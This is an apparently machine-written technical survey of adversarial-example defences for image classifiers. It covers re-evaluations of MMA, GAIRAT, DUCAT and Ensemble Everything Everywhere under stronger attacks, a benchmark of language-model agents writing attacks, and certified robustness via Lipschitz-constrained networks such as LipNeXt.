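The original test of MMA was thorough by the standards of its time. Ding and colleagues ran 320 PGD attacks on each CIFAR-10 image at each ℓ∞ budget. For ten of these, they attacked the network under test from different random starts. For the other 310, they attacked 31 other networks and tried the resulting perturbations on the network under test. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attempts failed. The MMA network with a d_max of 32/255 kept 47.18% accuracy at 8/255, slightly more than the 46.47% of Ding and colleagues' own adversarially trained network.

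AutoAttack lowered the MMA figure to 41.44%, below the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. MMA's claimed advantage was under one point, so a modest measurement error could reverse it.

On the MMA network, targeted APGD left robust accuracy 8.5 points lower than untargeted APGD did. The untargeted search therefore missed an adversarial perturbation within the budget on roughly one test image in twelve. FAB showed a similar pattern, with robust accuracy of 47.18% under the untargeted version and 42.47% under the targeted one. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the gap under APGD was 1.75 points. Only three CIFAR-10 networks had larger APGD gaps than MMA, and the robust accuracy of each fell more than 20 points below its published figure.

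A network with a gap of this kind can still be robust, because the gap comes from a fault in the untargeted test. A network by Alayrac and colleagues had a gap of nearly 6 points, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 56.03%, only 0.27 points below the published figure and still among the best.

Ding and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by running SPSA, an attack that needs only the network's outputs, on the first 100 test images. It never succeeded where PGD had failed. This check can reveal gradients that carry no useful information, but the success of the targeted attacks shows that MMA's gradients were useful. The difficulty was choosing which wrong class to target. The failure of a gradient-free attack is also weak evidence of robustness unless the attack is strong. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, left the MMA network at 55.53% accuracy, 14 points above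 the combined AutoAttack result. If SPSA was similarly weak here, it had little chance of finding the perturbations that PGD missed.

MMA's published ℓ2 result held up under stronger attacks. At a budget of 0.5, the network's robust accuracy fell only from 66.18% to 66.09%, and the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD differed by only 0.44 points. However, the other four CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested in ℓ2 all scored higher, between 66.44% and 72.91%.

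MMA's lead on MNIST survived. Under stronger attacks with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, its network's accuracy was 91.40%, down from the published 92.59%, compared with 88.50% for Mądry and colleagues' network. MMA's published ℓ2 figure was accurate but unremarkable, and its reported gain in the setting that researchers use most did not survive.

### Weighting images by the number of attack steps

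*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which leaves the attack in adversarial training unchanged but weights images unequally in the loss. The reasoning is that even a very large network can't fit every perturbed copy, so training should concentrate on the images nearest the decision boundary. To limit computation, GAIRAT estimates each image's distance from the boundary by the number of PGD steps it takes to fool the current network.

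For each image, the computer runs K steps of PGD and counts the steps, κ, at which the label is still correct. The weight is then

weight = [1 + tanh(λ + 5 × (1 − 2κ/K))] / 2

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and λ shifts the point at which the weight drops. After that, the method rescales the weights within each batch. With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that resists three steps has a weight of about 0.98, one that resists five has 0.5, and one that resists seven has 0.02. An image that PGD cannot fool in ten steps has a weight of about 0.00005, so it practically drops out of training.

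A low weight is reasonable if the image has a large margin but, as with MMA's cutoff, PGD may have missed a short perturbation. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images received weights below 0.2. It also compared the fifth of the images most vulnerable to PGD with the fifth most vulnerable to an attack on the logit gap. The two groups differed considerably, so weighting by PGD neglects many images that are vulnerable to the other attack.

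GAIRAT's published accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53.76%, 7 points above the 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) made one change to the attack, multiplying the network's logits by ten before computing the loss. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.89%, and to 43.27% with more steps and restarts. The same scaling weakened the attack on the network trained with ordinary adversarial training, so that network's lowest accuracy, 46.08%, was measured without scaling. Under the strongest of these attacks on each network, GAIRAT is about 3 points less accurate than ordinary adversarial training.

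Another common check had missed the problem. Running PGD for 200 very small steps hardly changed GAIRAT's accuracy.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect of scaling to restored gradients, citing Croce and Hein. That explanation fits poorly, because Croce and Hein restored gradients by dividing the logits, not by multiplying them. A more likely cause is that cross-entropy spreads the attack over all the rival classes, weighting each in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1, the closest rival 0.8 and the eight others 0.5 each. The closest rival then gets only about 14% of the weight given to rivals in the gradient, and the rest goes to classes that are further behind. With all logits multiplied by ten, the closest rival gets about 72%. If GAIRAT's training leaves the logits this close together, scaling them up concentrates the attack on the class that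 is easiest to reach.

GAIRAT's gain over ordinary adversarial training disappeared under AutoAttack. Gao and colleagues trained GAIRAT on an 18-layer network and measured 56.29% accuracy under PGD but 32.57% under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training scored 51.16% and 48.57%. Their own method gives every image a minimum weight and sets the rest separately for each attack used in training. It appeared to improve modestly on ordinary adversarial training under PGD, at 53.01%, but scored about the same under AutoAttack, at 48.60%.

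### Several methods under one protocol

Published networks differ in size, training schedule and tuning as well as training objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by training the same wide 28-layer network design with each method, using the same learning-rate schedule and stopping rule. They tuned every method for accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack at five budgets.

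TRADES has one loss term for labelling clean images correctly and another that penalises the largest change in the network's output that a perturbation within the budget can cause. MAIL-TRADES weights the training examples in TRADES, as GAIRAT does in ordinary adversarial training, but bases the weights on the network's output scores instead of a count of attack steps.

| Method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Mean margin, capped |
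|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% | 8.3/255 |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% | 8.6/255 |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% | 7.3/255 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 19.01% | 7.55% | 6.8/255 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 31.57% | 16.98% | 8.1/255 |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% | 8.6/255 |

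The last column estimates the mean margin by linear interpolation between the measured points (including one at 2/255), with margins capped at 16/255.

MMA aims to maximise the average margin, but by this estimate it produces a smaller one than ordinary adversarial training. In Ding and colleagues' own tests, MMA did slightly worse than adversarial training at small budgets and better at large ones. At 16/255 it scored 18.91%, against 12.33% for a network adversarially trained at 8/255. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, MMA does worse than adversarial training at every budget. They trained their own MMA network, so a better-tuned one might do somewhat better, but Croce and Hein found a similar result at 8/255 when they tested the original network.

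The reweighting methods do no better. GAIRAT has the highest clean accuracy in the table but the lowest robust accuracy at perturbation sizes of 8/255 and above. At 8/255, MAIL-TRADES scores about 4 points lower than unweighted TRADES. Xu and colleagues suggest that both methods perform poorly because they use indirect stand-ins for the margin.

DyART leads at 8/255, by 1.49 points over adversarial training and 0.41 over TRADES. The lead over TRADES is small, with reported spreads of 0.14 and 0.19 points. TRADES is ahead by 0.91 points at 12/255 and 0.80 at 16/255, so the two are about level on robustness alone. DyART's clearer advantage over TRADES is its clean accuracy, which is 2.6 points higher. DyART also did best at all five budgets on Tiny-ImageNet. At 8/255 it scored 18.02%, against 16.46% for adversarial training and 16.76% for TRADES. MART, a variant of adversarial training that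 puts more emphasis on misclassified images, came second at 17.79%.

DyART's gain has therefore held against AutoAttack, though the evidence comes from DyART's inventors and AutoAttack includes no attack designed specifically for DyART. The gain is also small compared with how much the baseline has improved. Ordinary adversarial training scores 53.20% in this table, 9 points more than Mądry and colleagues' network in the 2020 re-test. The objective is the same, but the network and many training details differ, including the use of averaged parameters and early stopping. If a new method beats only an old baseline, its whole gain could come from such details.

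### DyART taken apart

The experiment by Brooks and colleagues also shows how badly a weak attack can mislead a designer. They started from Elsayed and colleagues' linear estimate of the margin and added parts of DyART, using VGG-16, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For each version, the table gives the network they selected for its accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
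|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues' loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| with ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| with ordinary training first and DyART's cost | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| with distances from FAB and a soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| complete DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Under the cross-entropy attack, the version with DyART's cost function appears almost 16 points more robust than DyART itself, and its clean accuracy is much higher. But AutoAttack fools that version on nearly every image, so a designer who had only the cross-entropy results would have rejected DyART, the only network that is actually robust.

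Under AutoAttack, neither a period of ordinary training nor a loss that prioritises small margins produced more than slight robustness until the complete method added the exact gradient of the margin. These results don't support Brooks and colleagues' conclusion that both changes greatly improve robustness.

Elsayed and colleagues' shortcut may explain the false gains, because it rewards larger logits, and larger logits can weaken a cross-entropy attack. Brooks and colleagues did not rescale the logits to test this. They also had no adversarially trained VGG-16 for comparison, so the 33.24% result shows that DyART works on this network but not whether it beats adversarial training.

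DyART's accuracy also depended on how the network was chosen. The network with the best clean accuracy reached 84.89% on clean images but 0.01% under AutoAttack.

### Extra classes that absorb the attack

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a defence can resist it without having larger margins. One group of defences gives the network a second "dummy" output for every class, so a ten-class network has 20 logits. Training steers clean images towards their real class and perturbed copies towards the matching dummy class. If the network chooses a dummy class at test time, the classifier reports the matching real class.

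Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 5 for "cat", 4 for the dummy cat and 2 for "dog". If an attack lowers the cat logit to 3, the dummy cat has the highest logit, but the classifier still outputs "cat" because it counts the dummy as a cat. To change the output to "dog", the attacker must bring both cat logits below the dog logit. Standard attacks mainly target the real class, and training has made the dummy class the easiest one to move the image into.

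Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that lowers the logits of both the real class and its dummy. Its loss has a cross-entropy term for each, and at each step the term with the larger logit gets more weight. The weights change smoothly, because an abrupt switch between the two targets worked less well. They tried the attack on three forms of DUCAT, a 2024 defence of this type, at 8/255.

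| Defence | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, DAWA | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUCAT with adversarial training | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| DUCAT with MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| DUCAT with Consistency-AT | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

The DAWA figures come from 1,000 steps. With 100 steps, the attack still reduced the first defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.01%, and three steps were enough to lower it more than AutoAttack had with 4,900.

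DUCAT was appealing because it seemed to avoid the usual drop in clean accuracy. The first network labels 88.81% of clean images correctly, and under AutoAttack it also looked more robust than networks given ordinary adversarial training. Gao and colleagues' adversarially trained network of the same 18-layer type had 82.88% clean accuracy and 48.57% accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with that 48.57%, the first network's 29.52% suggests that the dummy classes raised clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the two networks come from different papers.

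### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, appeared promising because it had high clean accuracy without adversarial training, and because attacks on it produced perturbations that looked like the target class. Attacks on robust networks often produce such perturbations, so their presence seemed to rule out gradient masking.

The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and feeds them all to one network. Small classifiers compute logits from several layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these logits. CrossMax first shifts each layer's logits so that the highest is zero, then shifts each class's logits so that the highest across the layers is zero. The final score for a class is its third-highest shifted logit across the layers, so one or two layers that strongly favour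 a wrong class can't decide the result.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and reproduced the strong AutoAttack results, 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. They then designed an adaptive attack, which means one that takes account of how the particular defence works. On CIFAR-10 it proceeded as follows:

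1. PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%, already less than AutoAttack.
2. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching, and then trying the perturbations on the real defence, left 32.6%.
3. Averaging gradients over repeated random draws left 27.5%.
4. More averaging, more steps and a loss based on the logit gap left 11.3%.

Keeping the better of this attack and a separate one based on APGD reduced accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The largest drop came from removing CrossMax during the search, which shows that CrossMax had mostly been making adversarial perturbations harder for the attack to find. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images for each dataset, so the final figures could be off by several points, but sampling error cannot explain a fall of 50 points. They tested the version in the released code. The original paper reports higher scores for larger networks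 and for a combination with adversarial training, which had not been released.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the original evaluation with a test by Zimmermann and colleagues. They replaced the network's last layer and retrained it so that every image was certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby. The evaluation found one for only 60% of the images, so its attack was too weak to support a claim of robustness. Developers can run the same test before publishing.

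Claims that a defence is broken need as much scrutiny as claims that it is robust, because the attack itself may be faulty. An earlier version of the re-test ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's perturbation budget from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program that contains only the original defence and data.

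### Attacks written by language models

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which is one reason many defences are never tested against one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could design these attacks. It collected 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent, a language model that can run programs and revise its work, received a defence's code and 1,000 images to perturb. It succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unperturbed images.

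The best single agent on the research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. An agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course versions but fewer of the research defences. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that several agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the course versions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

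Most failures had little to do with the defences' robustness. The best agent got the defence to run in the required form in 31 of the 51 cases and obtained usable gradients in 22, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it could attack. No agent succeeded against any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. An agent's failure is therefore very weak evidence for a defence. A success isn't conclusive either, since Carlini and colleagues had to simplify some defences or guess their settings, and they warn against treating a success as a definitive break. But an attempt cost only about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so developers can afford to try one before making a claim.

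### What surviving an attack proves

Surviving an attack doesn't prove a lower bound on the margin, and how strongly it suggests one depends on how well the attack suits the network. TRADES and DyART change only the training, and they produce an ordinary network whose outputs vary smoothly enough for gradient attacks to use. Carlini and colleagues point out that dozens of variants of adversarial training are alike to an attacker, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. Years of failed attempts to break one variant are therefore some evidence that a new one is robust. Zhang and colleagues say that, apart from adversarial training, every defence supported only by experiments has eventually been broken.

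That experience is a poor guide to defences that change how the classifier reaches its answer, by using dummy classes, random noise or an unusual rule for combining layers. A good AutoAttack score for such a defence should carry little weight until someone has seriously attempted an adaptive attack. MMA and GAIRAT show that changing only the training can also make PGD overestimate robustness, although AutoAttack was enough to reveal the error in those two cases.

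One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's re-test had been trained to have provable guarantees. It is proven to classify 93.32% of the test images correctly under any ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to 0.3. Its measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so no future attack within that budget can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points.

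## How does limiting a network's sensitivity guarantee a margin?

A network's label can't change until another logit matches the largest one. If there is a limit on how fast the logits can change as the image changes, the gap between the top two logits sets a distance within which no attack can succeed. The Lipschitz constant, L, gives such a limit, since the distance between the logits of any two images is at most L times the distance between the images. The cautious prover in the earlier two-pixel example used a limit of this kind.

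### From a logit gap to a certified radius

Suppose a perturbation δ changes the list of logits by a vector Δ. With ℓ2 distances, the length of Δ is at most L‖δ‖. To change the label, the attacker has to lower the correct class's logit, raise a rival's, or both, and changes to the other logits are wasted. For a vector of length r, the most damaging choice lowers the correct logit by r/√2 and raises the rival by r/√2. The gap then falls by √2·r. No perturbation can therefore change the label if it is smaller than

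certified radius = logit gap / (√2 · L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and built a training method on it. The factor √2 arises because the two logits share one limited change. Dividing by L would ignore that an attacker can move both logits at once, while dividing by 2L would assume that each logit can move by the full r, which needs a vector of length √2·r.

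If L is 1 and the logit gap is 0.4, the certified radius is 0.4/1.414, or 0.283. That just exceeds 72/255 (0.282), a common test radius, so a correctly classified image with this gap counts towards certified accuracy at that radius. A radius of 36/255 needs a gap of about 0.2, 108/255 needs about 0.6, and a radius of 1 needs 1.41.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats each rival class separately. It multiplies the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in that layer. This version is never worse than the formula above, and it helps when two classes have similar weights, because a change in the image then changes both logits by similar amounts.

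Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network, since L is the same for every image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) extended it to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. These certificates were about 600 times faster to compute than comparable ones based on classifying many noisy copies of the image.

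With two classes, the certificate can equal the margin. Let d be the distance from an image to the decision boundary, negative on the other side, and let the logits be d/√2 and −d/√2. Moving the image changes d by at most the distance moved, so L is 1. The gap is √2·d, and the certified radius is d. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to come close to this ideal. In most networks, the logits change more slowly than the distance to the boundary in at least some places, so the certificate falls short of the margin.

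### Why ordinary networks get tiny certificates

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, even with two layers, but each layer's constant is easy to estimate. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The most W can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, called the spectral norm, and this is the layer's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the network.

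The product is usually far too large because it allows for the worst case, in which every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the two layers return their input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

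In a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the product of the layer constants at about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. A steeper slope may exist, so 40 could overstate the looseness. Using the steepest slope near each image instead of anywhere would have enlarged the certificates by only another 13%, so nearly all of the avoidable loss came from multiplying the layer constants.

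A large logit gap therefore doesn't guarantee by itself that the boundary is far away. Brau and colleagues measured the gap of an ordinary 56-layer network as they moved a CIFAR-10 image towards the boundary. It fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 gave a CIFAR-10 image a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a gap of only 0.34.

### Layers that preserve length

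An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing the input's length, so all of its singular values are 1. A chain of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying the layers' constants also gives 1, so the product is exact for such a chain.

Dividing each ordinary weight matrix by its spectral norm also gives a valid L of 1, but each layer can then shrink its input in all but one direction. If each layer keeps one direction and halves the others, a difference in the halved directions is about a million times smaller after 20 layers. Different images then get nearly the same logits, and their certificates are close to zero. *LipSSD* (2026), which describes an object detector with orthogonal layers, gives a related reason for keeping all the singular values near 1: small ones weaken the gradients that training depends on.

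Early work by Cisse and colleagues added a loss penalty for weight matrices that were not orthogonal. According to Brau and colleagues, this makes the matrices only close to orthogonal and does not strictly limit L. Most later methods train an unrestricted matrix V and compute a suitable W from it.

| Construction | How it produces W from V | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | A = V − Vᵀ, then W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | orthogonal | inverts a full-sized matrix |
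| Skew-orthogonal (SOC) | A = V − Vᵀ, then W = exp(A), as a series | orthogonal if the series is complete | needs several convolutions per layer, and stopping early leaves an error |
| Almost-orthogonal (AOL) | shrinks each column of V according to its overlap with all the columns | never stretches, may shrink | orthogonal only if V's columns are |
| Block reflector (BRO) | W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | orthogonal | one layer can only reflect |

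Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged. The matrix A in the first two rows is skew-symmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. In two dimensions, A has one free number, a. The exponential of A is a rotation by a radians, and the Cayley formula gives a rotation by 2·arctan(a).

The series for exp(A) is I + A + A²/2 and so on. With a = 1, stopping after those three terms gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 12%, and 20 such layers would multiply distances by about nine. SOC uses more terms, but some error remains. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that SOC layers can have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

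AOL does not require exact orthogonality, so it needs little computation. To get W, it divides each column of V by the square root of the sum of the absolute values of that column's dot products with every column, including itself. If the columns are at right angles, each is divided by its own length and W is orthogonal. Otherwise, the divisors are larger and W shrinks some directions. Hu and colleagues note that AOL layers end up nearly orthogonal after training anyway.

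The block reflector, which Lai and colleagues introduced, reverses the part of the input that lies in the directions of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. With the single column (1, 1), it turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), which also has length 5. V has fewer columns than rows, so computing the layer requires inverting only a small matrix, without a series. A single layer can't rotate its input by 90°, but two reflections in a row can.

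Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small array of weights at every position, and making that array orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, solved this with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns of different spatial frequency. At each frequency, a convolution that wraps around at the image's edges is one matrix acting on the channels (the values stored at each pixel). They apply the Cayley formula to each of these matrices and transform back. The block reflector is applied to convolutions in the same way.

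### Activations that preserve length

The ReLU between the matrices can reduce the distance between points. For example, (1, −2) and (1, −5) are 3 apart, but ReLU maps both to (1, 0). Later layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't restore the lost distance.

Lipschitz networks often use MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs with the larger first. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of its input and of the gradient. It can still bring different points together, as a classifier needs some operation to do. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) both become (2, 1). GroupSort does the same with larger groups.

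The absolute value function shows how much this matters. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. With ReLU, the obvious construction adds relu(x) to relu(−x), but limiting the spectral norm of both layers to 1 reduces the result to |x|/2. MaxMin gives exactly |x| under the same limit. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin sorts them, and the second layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2.

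### Training for larger gaps

A limit on L makes certificates easy to compute but doesn't make them large, so training also has to widen the logit gaps. Tsuzuku and colleagues' method does this by adding √2·L·c to each wrong logit before computing the loss, where c is the target radius. With L = 1 and a target of 36/255, it adds about 0.2. If an image has a correct logit of 1.0 and a highest wrong logit of 0.9, the wrong logit becomes 1.1, and the image counts as misclassified until training widens the original gap to more than 0.2.

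The method works with ordinary layers, whose constants change during training. It therefore estimates L again at every update, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. Because the head start depends on L, training can reduce the loss either by widening the gap or by making the network less sensitive. If c is extremely large, the loss is lowest when the network gives every image the same output, which makes it perfectly stable but useless for classification.

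GloRo, a later method, adds an extra class whose logit equals the best rival's plus √2·L·ε. An image is certified at ε when the extra class doesn't win, so ordinary classification training also trains the certificate. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduces a newer loss, EMMA, and compares it with GloRo. The paper also introduces LiResNet, a network built from linear residual blocks, which add their output to their input. EMMA adjusts the added amount separately for each class during training. According to Brau and colleagues, this encourages a large radius against the closest rival instead of equally against all rivals.

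The radii also depend on how much weight the loss gives each image. Prach and Lampert, who designed AOL, divide the logits by a number called the temperature before computing cross-entropy. With ten classes, no offset applied to the logits and a temperature of 1, an image with a gap of 0.4 to every rival gets a weight of 0.86 in training, and an image with no gap gets 0.90. Training therefore treats them almost alike and increases the average gap. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 0.14 and 0.90, so training concentrates on the image near the boundary. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

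Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss gives less weight to widening a gap that is already large. They argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large gap, so it shouldn't use that capacity to widen the gap for images it can already certify. The hinge in MMA and the cutoff in DyART are based on similar reasoning, but logit annealing sets the weighting by a proven lower bound on the margin, which a failed search for adversarial examples can't inflate.

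### A network for ℓ∞

Orthogonal matrices preserve ℓ2 length, so they suit ℓ2 perturbations. For ℓ∞, one construction replaces the usual weighted sum with a distance. Each unit stores a reference point w and a constant b, and outputs

‖x − w‖∞ + b

If a unit outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input x and its weight vector, moving x by at most ε in ℓ∞ changes the output by at most ε. A network made entirely of these units therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ∞. The certified radius is half the gap between the correct logit and the next largest, because the correct logit can fall by ε while another logit rises by ε. Certifying a radius of 8/255 therefore requires a gap of 16/255.

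*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves that two such layers are enough to certify every image in a training set, at a radius of half the smallest distance between images of different classes. The first layer stores all the training images, and the second finds the nearest one in each class. In CIFAR-10 that radius is 0.106, more than three times 8/255. The proof covers only the training images, and a network that only memorises them may do badly on new ones.

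Training these networks is hard because only the pixel with the largest difference affects a unit's output, so most gradients are zero. Earlier work began training with a smoother ℓp distance and raised p from about 8 to 1,000. Zhang and colleagues found that this relaxation allowed a six-layer network to have a Lipschitz constant of up to about 568 at the start of training. A wide gap then no longer implies a large radius, so a hinge loss on the gap is a poor training objective. Even after very long training, fewer than 2.5% of the training images reached the target gap. Zhang and colleagues switched to a loss that starts as cross-entropy and gradually becomes a hinge, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%. At the time, this was at least 5 percentage points higher than the accuracy from training on bounds for a whole region of inputs.

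### Results before LipNeXt

The table shows CIFAR-10 results in ℓ2 without generated training images, as Hu and colleagues collected them. LipNeXt is their own design.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
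| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (block reflector) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. A high temperature in the loss would produce this pattern, so the loss may explain more of it than the layer does.

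The choice of construction probably matters less than the table suggests. Lai and colleagues also compared seven ways of limiting L in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, with extra training images from a generative model. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The block reflector was best, but the Cayley layer reached 77.7%, about 16 points more than in the table. Most of the progress since 2021 therefore seems to have come from larger networks, better losses and more data. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy.

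### LipNeXt

Until 2026, most Lipschitz networks had no more than about 32 million parameters, and larger ones soon stopped improving. Hu and colleagues blamed the cost of converting V into W at every step. LipNeXt, which they published in January 2026, has no V. It starts with orthogonal matrices and keeps them orthogonal by multiplying each one by a small rotation at every update:

new W = W · exp(A), with A skew-symmetric and small

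The series for the exponential is very accurate when A is small. In the two-dimensional example, stopping after A²/2 stretches distances by 12% when a is 1, but by only about one part in ten million when a is 0.03. LipNeXt uses more terms when the update is larger. It also replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data, which removes the accumulated error.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, wrapping around at the edges, preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels beforehand, so that different combinations move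 in each block. Without any shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%, possibly because the network then loses information about position.

The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. If it took the absolute value of only half of them, it would be equivalent to MaxMin with a rotation before and after. Hu and colleagues used EMMA as the loss.

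These operations are simple enough to run in a 16-bit number format. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million parameters on the same hardware. LipNeXt's overall layout is based on recent image networks, but it leaves out attention, the central operation in transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

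With generated training images, the largest CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt, at 512 million parameters, had 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. An earlier network with BRONet's layers and 68 million parameters had 87.2% and 78.3%. LipNeXt's advantage in certified accuracy narrows at larger radii, to 55.8% against 54.5% at 108/255. LipNeXt therefore classified more than a third of the test images correctly but with a logit gap below 0.6.

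On ImageNet, the LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A separate LipNeXt model trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. Hu and colleagues report a 3-point improvement at 36/255, but their results include a BRONet trained with generated images that reached 40.7%. LipNeXt's certified accuracy was half a point higher without generated images, but it used about 23 times as many parameters.

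### Does size keep helping?

Hu and colleagues tested network size more systematically on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. They kept the network at 32 layers and widened it in four steps, each doubling the number of parameters, from 64 million to about a billion. Certified accuracy rose with each doubling, from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

Depth was less useful. At a fixed width, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then fell to 26.8% with 128. On the full ImageNet dataset, increasing the parameters from one billion to two billion raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at a radius of 1 and by 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255.

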